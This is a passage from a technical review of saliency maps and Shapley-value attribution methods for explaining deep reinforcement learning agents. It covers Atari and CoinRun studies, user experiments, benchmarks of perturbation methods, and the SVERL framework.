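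4. The distribution of inputs does not depend on the model's outputs. Zahavy, Baram and Mannor (2016), in *Graying the black box*, studied a Seaquest agent that never explored the bottom of the screen. Frames from there were off-distribution for this agent, but they could be routine for another. The policy also changes during training, and the frames change with it. If an agent's average map changes, the cause may be the network or the part of the game that it now reaches.

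5. Nothing that matters happens after the output. In Seaquest, the submarine has to surface for air. It loses a life if it surfaces without a rescued diver on board and earns a bonus if it has six. A map may highlight the divers on board, but it doesn't show which of these consequences made them matter, because the action value has already added up all the expected rewards.

### Gradients and erased objects

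Wang and colleagues' network partly avoids the first problem. Their "dueling" network has one branch for the state value and another for the advantages, which it combines as

Q(s,a) = V(s) + A(s,a) − the mean of A over all actions.

They drew one map from the gradient of V and another from the gradient of A for the best action, ignoring the signs. In the example above, V is 10x1 and the advantage of going left is x2, so the first map would highlight x1 and the second would highlight x2.

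"Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning" showed saliency maps for two moments in the racing game Enduro. On an open road, the value map highlighted the score and the horizon, where new cars appear. The advantage map showed little, which makes sense because steering hardly matters there. When a car was directly ahead, the advantage map highlighted it. This is a plausible account of what each branch of the network computes, but it rests on looking at the maps. Also, adding the same function of the state to every action's advantage changes the advantage map but not the Q-values, a weakness that later work found in maps of logits too.

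Zahavy and colleagues used gradient maps of a DQN's value estimates as one of several tools. In one Seaquest frame, the map highlighted a diver while the agent was shooting at it, and they concluded that the agent had mistaken the diver for an enemy. In another frame, the map didn't highlight the diver. Atrey and colleagues object that it is unclear what observation could disprove a claim of such a "misunderstanding".

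Zahavy and colleagues also noticed that maps for several games highlighted the displayed score. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to destroy a wall of bricks, only the score distinguishes the second wall from the first. The best agents of the time scored about 450 points, little more than the 448 that one wall is worth. The network may therefore have relied on the score and failed to recognise the second wall as the same task. Zahavy and colleagues suggested training an agent that couldn't see the score, which would have tested this, but didn't report doing so.

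Li and colleagues thought that pixel maps were too vague for people to understand, and scored whole objects instead. Their method finds the objects in a frame, paints over one of them with the background colour, and measures the change in the value of the chosen action:

w = Q(s,a) − Q(s without the object, a).

This method is occlusion with objects as the features. A positive score marks a "good" object, such as a pellet, and a negative score marks a "bad" one, such as a ghost. But a ghost that lowers the value of every direction equally gets a large negative score, even though it doesn't affect which way Pac-Man turns.

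Iyer, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks*, tested object saliency maps for Ms. Pac-Man on 40 people. In one task, participants watched a five-second clip and judged whether three object maps came from it. They were right 61.0% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and improved from 56.5% in the first half of the trials to 65.5% in the second.

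In the other task, participants had to predict Pac-Man's next move. Those who saw object maps after the clip were right 58.0% of the time, and those who saw ordinary screenshots were right 56.5% of the time. The difference is not significant, but the maps did this well without showing the walls or identifying the objects. The maps helped most when the agent did something unexpected. In one scene, 75% of the screenshot group expected Pac-Man to turn left for a cherry, while 60% of the map group correctly predicted that it would continue down towards some pellets. But in another scene, the screenshot group did significantly better.

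### Blurring one spot at a time

Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, found gradient maps of Atari agents hard to interpret, so they perturbed the input instead. They blurred a small region of the image rather than covering it with a grey square, which would have added sharp edges. In their view, blurring the ball in Pong makes the agent less certain where the ball is.

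To blur the frame I around position (i, j), they mixed it with a blurred copy A(I) of the whole frame:

Φ(I, i, j) = I ⊙ (1 − M) + A(I) ⊙ M,

where ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel. The mask M is a Gaussian bump centred on (i, j), with a standard deviation of 5 pixels. Five pixels from the centre, the blurred copy therefore has about 61% of the weight that it has at the centre.

Their agents were actor-critic networks with a memory. For each position, they blurred only the current frame, left the memory of earlier frames intact, and computed two scores:

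actor's score = ½ × the sum over all actions of (logit before − logit after)²

critic's score = ½ × (V before − V after)².

They blurred the frame at every fifth pixel in each direction, which takes 256 runs of the network per frame on a screen of 80 by 80 pixels. They drew the actor's map in blue and the critic's in red.

Separate maps distinguish what affects the choice of action from what affects the estimated value of the situation, much as Wang and colleagues' maps do. But the actor's score measures changes in the logits, so it can be high even when the policy stays the same. If blurring a region changes the logits from (2, 1, 0) to (1, 1, 0), the policy changes and the score is 0.5. If blurring changes them to (3, 2, 1), the score is 1.5, although every action keeps the same probability. Greydanus and colleagues used logits rather than probabilities because they gave sharper maps. The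 score also squares the changes, which removes their sign, so the map doesn't show which action a region favoured.

They applied the method to agents that played better than people, and described what they saw:

- In Pong, two paddles hit a ball back and forth. The agent beat the game's built-in opponent over 95% of the time, often with a shot that the opponent couldn't return. As the ball approached, the agent's map centred on its own paddle and showed little else, not even the ball. After the winning shot, the map centred on the ball. Greydanus and colleagues concluded that the agent had learned a precise series of moves that worked because the game is deterministic, and that it had overfitted to this opponent.
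- In Space Invaders, the actor's map highlighted one alien before the agent fired, and the critic's map then highlighted the same alien. They took this as evidence that the agent aimed at individual targets.
- In Breakout, strong agents dig a tunnel through one side of the wall, so that the ball can bounce around above the bricks and score quickly. Greydanus and colleagues expected the site of the tunnel to stand out from early in the game. Instead, the critic's map lit up there suddenly and stayed lit for the next 70 frames, which they described as entering a "tunneling mode".

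The Pong result is the most surprising, but the map supports it only weakly. The agent may have tracked the ball through its memory, in which case blurring a single frame would have had little effect. Greydanus and colleagues studied the memory separately by shrinking its contents by 1%. In Pong and Breakout, this changed the policy most just before the ball reached the paddle, when the agent needs the ball's position. They add that the policy may simply be most sensitive to any disturbance at that moment.

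The maps were also useful for agents that played badly. In Ms. Pac-Man, they showed no response to the ghosts, so the researchers checked the rewards and found that the agent received zero when a ghost caught it. They could confirm this without trusting the map. An agent that is caught still loses future points, but that signal is weaker and more delayed than a direct penalty.

### A cue planted on purpose

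Greydanus and colleagues also ran an experiment where they knew in advance part of what the maps should show. They added "hint pixels" to the top of each frame to encode the action that a strong expert agent considered best, then trained new agents to predict the expert's actions. Control agents were trained the same way but with random hint pixels, so they had to rely on the game itself. Both groups reached human-level scores, and the researchers couldn't tell them apart by watching them play. The saliency maps for the two groups differed clearly in all three games, and those for the agents with useful hints showed high saliency on the hint pixels.

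Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026), in *A Differentiable Atari VCS*, note that this is the only case in which Greydanus and colleagues verified their maps. It is a real test but an easy one, because the cue was small, separate from the game and revealed the answer. These agents also learned by imitating an expert rather than from rewards, so they were more like ordinary classifiers than the agents whose strategies the maps were supposed to explain.

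The researchers then asked 31 students to compare a Breakout agent that had useful hints with a control agent. The students watched videos of both, first without maps and then with them, and said which agent had the more robust strategy:

| Answer | Without maps | With maps |
|---|---|---|
| Control agent (correct) | 35.5% | 58.1% |
| Agent with useful hints | 48.4% | 25.8% |
| Can't tell | 16.1% | 16.1% |

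The number of correct answers rose from 11 to 18. With the maps, 67.7% of the students recognised that the other agent relied mainly on the hint pixels. As in the experiment with huskies and wolves, no comparison group watched a second time without maps, and the flaw was easy to show on a heatmap. The students judged only one pair of agents, so the result may not hold for subtler faults.

### Which explanations had been tested?

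Atrey and colleagues later listed claims that researchers had based on saliency maps of agents, and recorded whether an experiment backed each one. They recorded no experiment for the eight claims by Greydanus and colleagues, the two by Zahavy and colleagues or the one by Wang and colleagues.

| Claim | Evidence at the time |
|---|---|
| In Enduro, the value depends on the horizon and the advantage on nearby cars | Viewing maps |
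| In Seaquest, the agent mistakes divers for enemies | Viewing maps |
| DQNs rely on the displayed score | Viewing maps, with an experiment suggested |
| In Pong, the agent relies on its own paddle and has overfitted to the opponent | Viewing maps |
| In Breakout, the agent enters a tunnelling mode | Viewing maps |
| Maps can reveal reliance on hint pixels | Experiment with a planted cue |
| Maps help people recognise the more robust agent | Experiment with 31 students |
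| Object maps help people predict Pac-Man's moves as well as screenshots do | Experiment with 40 people |

To test the popular idea that Breakout agents aim at tunnels, Atrey and colleagues moved the tunnel. The highlighted region in the saliency map didn't reliably move with it.

Pong shows why saliency maps need to be checked by experiment. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, trained agents whose maps looked sensible. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, describe these maps as highlighting the ball and both paddles. But when Delfosse and colleagues made the opponent invisible without changing how it played, the agents could no longer catch the ball. The built-in opponent moves up and down with the ball, and the agents had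 learned to infer the ball's height from the opponent's paddle.

The maps correctly showed that the opponent's paddle affected the output, but they couldn't show that the agent used it as a substitute for the ball. Blüml and colleagues also describe a version of Pong in which the opponent stands still while the ball approaches the agent, and this change lowers the agent's performance too. These findings fit Greydanus and colleagues' conclusion that their agent had overfitted to its opponent, but suggest a different mechanism from a memorised series of moves. Both accounts could be right, since the agents differed.

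More recent work combines maps with such experiments. Greydanus and colleagues had used frames from games played by fully trained agents to compare agents at different stages of training. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* also keeps the frames fixed, so any change in the maps must come from the network. It adds up the saliency for each object and tracks the totals during training. In Breakout, saliency first shifted from the bricks and the score display towards the ball and the paddle for agents trained with four algorithms. Later, the bricks' share rose to about 60% for DQN and a related algorithm, QR-DQN, but stayed near 20% for two actor-critic algorithms, A2C and PPO. QR-DQN still played about as well as A2C and PPO, as measured by game score.

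The researchers then changed the colour of the bricks. DQN and QR-DQN agents failed almost completely, while A2C and PPO agents played about as well as before. Recolouring the score display and the wall above the bricks had no measurable effect on any of the agents. This is some evidence against Zahavy and colleagues' suspicion about the score, but a recoloured score may still be readable. The experiment also didn't examine the second wall separately.

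## Testing saliency maps of agents, 2019 to 2022

Atrey and colleagues reviewed 90 papers for claims about agents based on saliency maps. They found 46 claims in 11 papers, all about Atari games. In every claim, researchers took the highlighted area to be the agent's focus, and in 40 they also explained the agent's behaviour. Only three claims came with further experimental evidence.

Further tests supported those three claims. Saliency maps suggested that a Ms. Pac-Man agent had memorised its route, and the agent ignored an extra pellet that the researchers put right beside it. A Space Invaders agent always fired from the far left, and it kept doing so when the researchers turned the formation of ships upside down, although firing from there no longer worked. The third claim was that a Seaquest agent hadn't learned to surface for air, and in further games suffocation was its main cause of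 death. Saliency maps can therefore lead to correct ideas, but nobody had checked the other 43 claims.

### Changing the game instead of the pixels

Most saliency methods change pixels, but a claim such as "the agent aims at tunnels" is about the game, and blurring a patch of bricks doesn't rearrange them. Atrey and colleagues therefore changed the game's underlying state and rendered the new frame from it. They used Toybox, a reimplementation of Atari games in which researchers can set the position of every object.

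Such changes also need care. Mirroring the wall in Breakout moves the tunnel but keeps it intact. In a game with enemies, moving the player changes its distance from all of them at once, so it would be hard to tell which of these differences caused any effect.

The claim also has to be specific enough to fail. Atrey and colleagues recommend this form:

X is salient ⇒ the agent has learned R, which results in behaviour B.

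Here X is a set of things in the game and R is what the agent has learned to represent. In Breakout, for example, the bricks are salient, so the agent has learned to identify a partly finished tunnel and moves its paddle to send the ball there. If that is right, the saliency should follow the tunnel when the tunnel moves.

They tested three claims of this kind with gradient maps, object maps and Greydanus and colleagues' blur method.

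**The tunnel in Breakout.** The researchers shifted the whole wall of bricks sideways, including the tunnel. Saliency at the tunnel grew weaker when it moved left and stronger when it moved right. The paddle was on the right, which might have explained this, so they also moved the paddle and the ball to the far left. Saliency at the tunnel still depended heavily on the tunnel's position, which counts against the idea that the agent recognises tunnels in general. The test measured saliency and not where the ball went, so the agent might still aim at a tunnel in the usual place.

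In Amidar, the player has to cover a network of passages while avoiding enemies. The displayed score was often as salient as the player's figure, so the agent may have used it to track its position on its route. Atrey and colleagues altered the display in four ways: they reset it to zero every few steps, replaced it with random numbers, froze it, or made it count down from 3,000. The agent's play got worse to differing degrees, usually because it died early, but the display's saliency followed nearly the same pattern as in normal play. For all three saliency methods, the correlation between the change in reward and the change in saliency was between −0.10 and 0.29. The maps correctly showed that the score affected the agent, but they were almost no help in predicting which changes to the score would harm its play.

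**The enemies in Amidar.** Over 1,000 frames, object maps showed no consistent relationship between an enemy's distance and its saliency, although nearby enemies seemed more salient to someone watching the maps, as one would expect if the agent had learned to dodge them. Moving the enemies closer or further away made no significant difference either. With the blur method, closer enemies were somewhat more salient in ordinary play, with correlations between distance and saliency from −0.19 to −0.32 for the five enemies. But moving them had no consistent effect, so something else that varies with distance may produce the pattern.

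Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps of agents are an exploratory tool, good for suggesting hypotheses, rather than an explanatory one. The advice is sound, but the evidence for it is narrow. They tested three hypotheses on two games, using agents without memory that they had trained with a single algorithm, A2C. They also picked the hypotheses themselves, so the results don't show how often claims based on maps are wrong.

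Later researchers have mostly used saliency maps for exploration. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* found only two earlier studies that had analysed agents' maps systematically and quantitatively. In one, from 2021, the maps of PPO agents came to resemble the gaze of human players as the agents improved. In 2026, Maier and colleagues still objected that nobody knows the true reasons for a deep network's decisions, so heatmaps cannot be checked against them. They proposed a differentiable version of the Atari console itself as a test case whose workings are fully known.

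### Why this action and not another?

Many saliency scores don't isolate what affects the agent's choice of action. *Explain Your Move* (Puri, Verma and colleagues, 2019) gives a chess position where White's best move puts a bishop on b6, trapping Black's rook and queen. White's queen plays no part in the trap, but removing it lowers the value of every move, so the formulas of Greydanus and colleagues and of Iyer and colleagues both highlight it.

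Their method, SARFA (specific and relevant feature attribution), removes a feature and compares the action values before and after. It has two ingredients:

1. Specificity. Softmax turns the action values into shares. Δp is the amount by which the chosen action's share falls when the feature is gone.
2. Relevance. A second softmax covers only the other actions. If r and r′ are an action's shares before and after the change, then D = Σ r′ × ln(r′/r) measures how much the other actions have shifted relative to each other, and K = 1/(1 + D).

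The score is the harmonic mean of the two, which is low if either is low:

S = 2KΔp / (K + Δp).

Suppose an agent can choose between actions A, B and C, with values of 2, 1 and 0, and picks A. The table shows what happens when one of three features disappears. The last two columns compare SARFA with object saliency, which is the fall in A's value.

| Effect of removing the feature | New values | Δp | K | SARFA | Object saliency |
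|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All values fall by 1 | 1, 0, −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Only A falls, by 2 | 0, 1, 0 | 0.45 | 1 | 0.62 | 2 |
| Only B rises, by 2 | 2, 3, 0 | 0.41 | 0.85 | 0.55 | 0 |

The first feature is like the white queen, and SARFA correctly gives it a low score. The third is like a black pawn in the same position, whose removal would make a different bishop move more attractive. Puri and colleagues want such features to score low, but the relevance term barely helps in this example, since the score would be 0.58 without it. With only two actions it never helps, because the one remaining action always has a share of 1. It isn't obvious that the pawn should score low, though, because it is part of the explanation if we ask why the agent preferred one bishop move to the other.

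Puri and colleagues tested SARFA mainly on Stockfish, a chess program. They gave 40 players of good club strength 15 puzzles, either without a map or with one of three kinds of map explaining the program's move.

| Map | Puzzles solved | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.7% | 78 seconds |
| SARFA | 72.4% | 67 seconds |
| Greydanus and colleagues' formula | 40.8% | 71 seconds |
| Iyer and colleagues' formula | 24.6% | 102 seconds |

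Both older formulas apparently did worse than no map. But the paper's text describes the maps from Iyer and colleagues' formula as marginally better than none, so the order of the bottom two rows is doubtful.

Three experts also marked the pieces that mattered in each of 100 puzzles. SARFA's scores matched their choices well, with an AUC of 0.92, meaning that a marked piece outscored an unmarked one 92% of the time. Both tests measure whether a map points to the pieces that matter for the solution. A map that does is a good hint to the solution, but Stockfish could have reached the same move by a calculation that people wouldn't recognise.

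Puri and colleagues also acknowledge that SARFA can't show that an empty square was important, because it only removes pieces, and that it can miss pieces that matter together, because it removes them one at a time.

### Five methods on four games

*Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (Huber, Limmer and André, 2021) tested faithfulness to the agent rather than to human experts. It compared occlusion, LIME, RISE, the blur method and SARFA on DQN agents for Ms. Pac-Man, Breakout, Frostbite and Space Invaders, using 1,000 states from each game.

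First they randomised the networks layer by layer, starting from the output. Most of the maps changed a good deal, as they should, but the blur method's maps depended little on the output layer, which most directly determines the action. Covering the spots in black instead of blurring them hardly changed this. Scoring only the chosen action, instead of adding up the changes for all actions, made the maps far more sensitive to the output layer. This supports Puri and colleagues' criticism of formulas that mix all the actions.

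LIME also looked suspicious on one measure, edge similarity, but the cause is probably harmless. LIME divides a frame into the same superpixels whatever the weights are, so the superpixel borders appear in every map.

Then came an insertion test, which starts from a fully hidden frame and restores the highest-scoring pixels first. Huber and colleagues ran it with two outputs. One was the chosen action's value, which they used to judge how well a map captures the state value. The other was its advantage, which they used for the choice of action. These are the areas under the curves when black pixels hide the frame, so higher is better:

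| Method | Pac-Man, value | Pac-Man, advantage | Breakout, value | Breakout, advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 3.08 | 1.23 | 3.16 | 0.02 |
| Blur method | 0.66 | 0.15 | 3.04 | 0.19 |
| SARFA | 0.83 | 1.70 | 1.97 | 0.53 |
| RISE | 1.01 | 0.21 | 3.39 | 0.29 |
| LIME, one of three versions | 2.47 | 0.67 | 6.12 | 0.71 |
| Random map | 0.53 | 0.06 | 2.13 | 0.07 |

SARFA had the best advantage score in every game except Breakout, where this version of LIME beat it. Occlusion was much better than SARFA at capturing the value. For example, every method except SARFA regularly highlighted the game score on the screen, which is a good clue to how well the game is going but is usually little help in deciding which way to move.

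The ranking also depended on how the test hid pixels. When it used random colours instead of black, no method beat a random map on advantage in Frostbite or Space Invaders. Huber and colleagues then changed occlusion to use grey squares and SARFA to use blurring. Both did much better on the random-colour test but fell to about the level of a random map on the black test.

Huber and colleagues therefore say the choice of method should depend on whether the user wants to explain the state value or the choice of action, and on which kind of perturbation is meaningful for the application. Users have to choose between values and actions because the agent's output combines the two. The dependence on the perturbation looks more like a defect of the methods. It also weakens the benchmark as a measure of faithfulness, as it does in deletion tests on photographs. Huber and colleagues had also tuned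 the methods' settings on the same kind of insertion test, so the scores show the methods at close to their best.

### What people learn from the maps

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) tested saliency maps on 124 people with no training in AI. The participants watched an agent play a simple strategy game in which it had to attack one of four objects each turn. They predicted each of the agent's 14 choices, then saw what it did, and at the end described how it made decisions.

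One group got no explanation, one got saliency maps, one got "reward bars", and one got both. The bars came from an agent that learns a separate action value for each type of reward, such as damage to enemies or damage to friends. The separate values add up to the overall one:

Q(s,a) = the sum over reward types c of Q_c(s,a).

People who saw both kinds of explanation described the agent significantly better than people who saw neither (p = 0.005). The difference between everyone who saw bars and everyone who didn't was also significant (p = 0.012), but the corresponding difference for maps was not (p = 0.086).

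People seemed to learn different things from the bars and the maps. The agent predicted penalties for hurting its friends even when it was attacking enemies, a flaw left over from training, when it had sometimes attacked friends at random. Only eight people noticed this, and all had seen the bars. Fifteen people noticed that the agent behaved differently when it was about to die, and ten of those had seen the maps.

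None of the explanations consistently helped people predict the agent's next move, and nobody got better with practice. At three of the 14 decisions, the group with both explanations did worst and the group with none did best. The group with both also ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined.

In that study, the researchers chose the situations that people saw. Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2021), in *Local and global explanations of agent behavior*, tested how much this choice matters. They trained three Pac-Man agents with different rewards: one for points, one only for eating power pills, and one for points with an extra penalty for being caught by a ghost. They showed 133 people short videos of the agents.

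Half the participants saw randomly chosen scenes. The others saw scenes that weren't too similar to each other and in which the best action was worth much more than the second best. Half of each group also saw LRP maps as green highlights. Participants had to name the objects that mattered most to each agent, losing points for wrong answers, and pick the better player from each pair of agents.

| Videos | Score for naming objects | Better agent picked |
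|---|---|---|
| Random scenes | 1.50 | 54% |
| Random scenes with maps | 0.73 | 65% |
| Selected scenes | 2.50 | 70% |
| Selected scenes with maps | 2.55 | 71% |

Selecting the scenes clearly helped people name the right objects, with or without maps. It also helped them pick the better agent, though this effect was significant only without maps. Adding maps made no significant difference to either task. The most encouraging results for maps were the rise from 54% to 65% (p = 0.062) and some improvement in people's written descriptions of the agents' strategies when the scenes were well chosen (p = 0.088).

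Most people didn't mention the maps when they justified their answers. Moving highlights in a video are hard to follow, and people misread them. In pilot tests, some took scattered highlights to mean that the agent was good because it considered everything, when it had not learned what mattered. Huber and colleagues suggest that maps of agents are harder to use than maps of classifiers. With a photograph, it may be enough to recognise the highlighted object, but with an agent the viewer also has to work out how that object affects a long-term strategy.

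A follow-up, *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022), kept the selected scenes but replaced the saliency maps with reward bars. It did so partly because the maps had performed poorly, and partly because the bars show values the agent uses to decide, whereas a map is computed afterwards.

### Checking a map by editing the network

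The best case for attribution in agents comes from researchers who used it to make predictions and then tested them. *Understanding RL Vision* (Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) studied an agent for CoinRun, a game in which the player runs and jumps past enemies and buzzsaws to a coin at the end of the level. The game generates every level at random, so the agent can't memorise a route. The coin is the only reward, so the state value is roughly the agent's estimate of its chance of reaching the coin, slightly discounted for time.

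"Understanding RL Vision" used Integrated Gradients to explain the state value, but scored the activations of a hidden layer instead of the pixels. The path ran from zero activation to the actual activations. Strictly speaking, this is component attribution, but the layer's activations are arranged by position, so the scores could still be drawn over the frame. The paper then grouped the layer's channels into a few features, which responded to objects such as coins, buzzsaws and enemies moving left.

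This helped them trace particular mistakes. In one frame, the estimated chance of success rose from 95% to 98% because a curved shape in the background resembled a coin. In another, it fell from 94% to 85%, mainly because the network misidentified the agent's crouching figure as a buzzsaw.

If the buzzsaw feature really is how the network detects buzzsaws, deleting it should make the agent run into them and change little else. Hilton and colleagues edited the next layer's weights to remove the feature's direction v from the activations h:

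h becomes h − (v·h / ‖v‖²) × v.

They did the same for enemies moving left and ran each network on 10,000 levels. The table shows the percentage of levels that the agent failed, by cause:

| Network | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Without the buzzsaw feature | 12.76 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Without the feature for enemies moving left | 0.36 | 4.69 | 0.97 | 0.07 |

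Both predictions came true. The extra collisions with enemies moving right aren't surprising, since enemies can turn round. The successful predictions are much stronger evidence than a plausible heatmap, because the edits could easily have had no effect or ruined the agent's play altogether.

In the same experiment, Hilton and colleagues also made the buzzsaws invisible. The original agent then failed 32.2% of levels because of them, far more than the edited agent did when they were visible. The edited network must therefore have had other ways to detect buzzsaws, which the attributions had missed. Repeating the edit made the agent at most about 50% blind to buzzsaws before its other abilities suffered.

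The buzzsaw feature also had some odd scores, sometimes positive at one position and negative right next to it. Hilton and colleagues' best guess is that this comes from objects that tend to appear together. If coins and long walls both mark the end of a level, a network can add 1 percentage point for each, or add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall. The total is 2 either way, but the second network's map would give the wall a negative score, as if it were a bad sign.

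The coin's positive score is also ambiguous. It means that seeing a coin raises the estimated chance of success, but the agent could be heading for either the coin or the end of the level, because the two were always in the same place during training. When later experiments moved the coin, CoinRun agents tended to run to the end of the level anyway.

The success may also depend on the game's variety. Hilton and colleagues trained further agents on between 100 and 100,000 different levels, and two researchers judged whether eight features of each network made sense. They judged that between 4% and 53% of the features made sense in agents trained on 100 levels, and between 70% and 96% in agents trained on 100,000. The judges could partly guess which network they were looking at, and Hilton and colleagues call the link between variety and interpretability "highly unproven". If the link holds,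 the Atari games in the other studies, which repeat the same few screens, are among the harder games in which to interpret a saliency map.

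## Separate attributions for an agent's actions, return and value estimates, 2023 to 2026

The CoinRun attributions explained the agent's estimate of its chance of success. An agent's actions and its actual return are separate things to explain.

Beechey and colleagues published SVERL (Shapley Values for Explaining Reinforcement Learning) in 2023 and extended it in 2025. The framework gives separate attributions for an agent's behaviour (the probability of an action), outcome (the expected return) and prediction (an estimate of that return).

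### Three characteristic functions

Each attribution is a set of Shapley values, so each needs a characteristic function that gives a result for every subset of known features. A policy doesn't specify what the agent would do if it could see only part of its input. SVERL uses other states that the agent visits to define this.

Let p(s′) be the share of its time that an agent with policy π spends in state s′. Let C be the set of known features and s_C their values in the state s that we want to explain. Then p(s′ | s_C) is the share of time spent in s′, counting only the states that match s on the known features. The three characteristic functions are:

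- Behaviour: the sum over s′ of p(s′ | s_C) × π(s′, a), which is the average probability of action a in the matching states.
- Outcome: the expected return from s if the agent uses those average probabilities whenever it is in s and follows its normal policy everywhere else.
- Prediction: the sum over s′ of p(s′ | s_C) × V(s′), which is the average value estimate in the matching states.

The outcome function uses the average probabilities from the behaviour function, so it also depends on the states the agent visits. All three functions are versions of the conditional characteristic function that use the agent's own experience instead of a fixed dataset.

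Outcome and prediction attributions both concern the return, but when a feature is hidden for an outcome attribution, the agent has to act without it. For a prediction attribution, only the person or network estimating the return loses the feature, and the agent still sees everything.

### A car at two junctions

Beechey and colleagues illustrate this with a car that follows road signs. The sign at the first junction points right and shows 10 miles, so the car turns right. The sign at the second points left and shows 2 miles, so the car turns left and arrives. Each turn gives a reward of −1 and arriving adds 10, so the undiscounted return is 8 from the first junction and 9 from the second. Turning left at the first junction would also have led to the destination, by an equally long route.

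The table shows the three characteristic functions at the first sign.

| Known features | Probability of turning right | Expected return | Predicted return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.5 | 8 | 8.5 |
| Direction only | 1 | 8 | 8 |
| Distance only | 1 | 8 | 8 |
| Both | 1 | 8 | 8 |
| **Score for each feature** | **0.25** | **0** | **−0.25** |

The car visits each junction equally often, so the probability of turning right is 0.5 when neither feature is known. Either feature alone identifies the junction, so each gets half of the rise to 1. The return stays at 8 because both routes are equally long. The prediction falls from the average of 8.5 to 8 once either feature shows that the car is still at the first junction.

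The sign makes no difference to the return. It is only evidence that the car still has some way to go, so it would be a mistake to read the last column as an explanation of the return and conclude that the sign lowers the return by half a point.

A feature can also affect the outcome but have a prediction score of zero. In noughts and crosses, every game between two perfect players ends in a draw, so the expected return is zero in every state. Beechey and colleagues consider a position where the agent must block a line or lose. The prediction scores are zero for all nine squares, because no square helps predict a result that never varies. The outcome scores are highest for the opponent's two marks, because an agent that couldn't see them might fail to block.

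The scores also depend on where the agent spends its time. Suppose half of the car's trips start at the second junction. The car then meets the second sign twice as often as the first, so the probability of turning right when neither feature is known is 1/3 instead of 1/2. Direction and distance now get 1/3 each for the right turn at the first sign, although the car still does the same thing at each sign. Changing an agent's policy in one part of a game can likewise change the explanation of a state somewhere else.

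### What would the agent do without the feature?

At the second sign, a wrong turn takes the car off the map and ends the trip with a return of −1. If the car chose at random, its expected return would be (9 − 1)/2 = 4. Beechey and colleagues compare two assumptions about what the car does when part of the sign is hidden. Under the first, it follows the arrow if the arrow is visible and otherwise chooses at random. Under the second, it can also recognise the junction from the distance on the sign.

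| Known features | Return if the car uses only the arrow | Return if the car can use either feature |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 4 | 4 |
| Direction only | 9 | 9 |
| Distance only | 4 | 9 |
| Both | 9 | 9 |
| **Scores for direction and distance** | **5 and 0** | **2.5 and 2.5** |

The two cars behave identically as long as they can see the whole sign, so watching them drive can't show which scores are right. Shapley's axioms don't help either, because they apply only once someone has chosen a characteristic function. Separating the three targets makes it clear what the scores are about, but someone still has to choose the characteristic function.

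SVERL's own characteristic function gives the arrows and the distances 2.5 each, although Beechey and colleagues describe the car as following the arrows and not using the distances. They justify the function with a proof that, among all policies that see only the known features, the averaged policy has the smallest mean squared difference from the original. This makes it the best guess at the agent's action from partial information, which may differ from what the agent would do if it had only that information.

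The marginal characteristic function would give 5 and 0 for a car that reads only the arrow. Beechey and colleagues prefer the conditional one for two reasons. First, neural networks rarely ignore a feature completely, so giving unused features zero seldom matters in practice. Second, mixing features from different states can create a sign that points right at 2 miles. The car never meets such a sign, so its response would be hard to interpret. They also considered training new agents on subsets of the features, but such agents may not learn a stable policy and may solve the task differently from the original.

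### Reading the scores

A feature's scores for the action, the return and the value estimate can disagree. In a small version of the code-breaking game Mastermind, the agent has to find a two-letter code made of As and Bs. It guesses AA and learns that one letter is right, so the code must be AB or BA. This clue gets a positive score for the next guess and for the return because it narrows down the choice. It gets a negative score for the value estimate because a clue of zero would have left only BB, and the expected result would have been better.

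Averaging the scores over an agent's experience doesn't give a general ranking of features. Beechey and colleagues prove that behaviour and prediction scores always average zero. In the car example, direction scores 0.25 for turning right at the first sign and −0.25 at the second. Outcome scores can have a nonzero average, but its meaning isn't yet clear.

Incorrect scores are also easy to explain. In the 2023 version of their paper, Beechey and colleagues accidentally swapped the scores for a taxi's two coordinates and still interpreted them. They say they misread the scores because they looked at only some of the feature subsets that a Shapley value averages over. They recommend treating any interpretation as a hypothesis to test. They have not yet studied whether the three kinds of explanation help users.

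### What earlier studies had explained

Published in October 2026, the survey by Saulières shows how much work this distinction affects. It covers 238 papers on explainable reinforcement learning up to 2024. In 54 of them, researchers explained an action by scoring the features of the state:

| Method | Papers |
|---|---|
| Saliency maps | 32 |
| SHAP | 13 |
| LIME | 3 |
| Counterfactual states (a similar state where the agent would act differently) | 5 |
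| Other | 2 |

The numbers add up to 55, so one paper was evidently counted twice. Another 31 papers explained an action by its expected consequences, such as the states or rewards it would lead to. Only 55 of the 238 papers compared their explanations with those of another method for reinforcement learning, so there is little evidence about which method suits which purpose.

Beechey and colleagues sort the earlier uses of SHAP by what they explained, and find that none explained outcomes. Some researchers applied SHAP to a value network, which explains the network's prediction but not how features affect the agent's behaviour or the return it receives. Others applied it to the chosen action, which is a problem when actions are numbered options. If 0 means left, 1 means stop and 2 means right, the average of left and right is "stop". SVERL avoids this by averaging the probability of each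 action separately.

### Learning the scores instead of computing them

Exact SVERL scores take a lot of computation because every subset of the features requires an average over the states. A four-by-four Minesweeper board has 65,536 subsets of features and about 175,000 states, so a single explanation can involve about 11 billion terms. Beechey and colleagues treat this game as close to the limit of exact computation.

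Beechey and Şimşek (2025), in *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, train neural networks to estimate the scores instead. Their method, FastSVERL, has two main parts:

1. A characteristic model receives a state in which a special value replaces the hidden features, and learns to predict the agent's action probabilities. Different states look the same once some of their features are hidden, so the model can't predict each one correctly. The squared error is smallest when it predicts their average, which is exactly the characteristic function.
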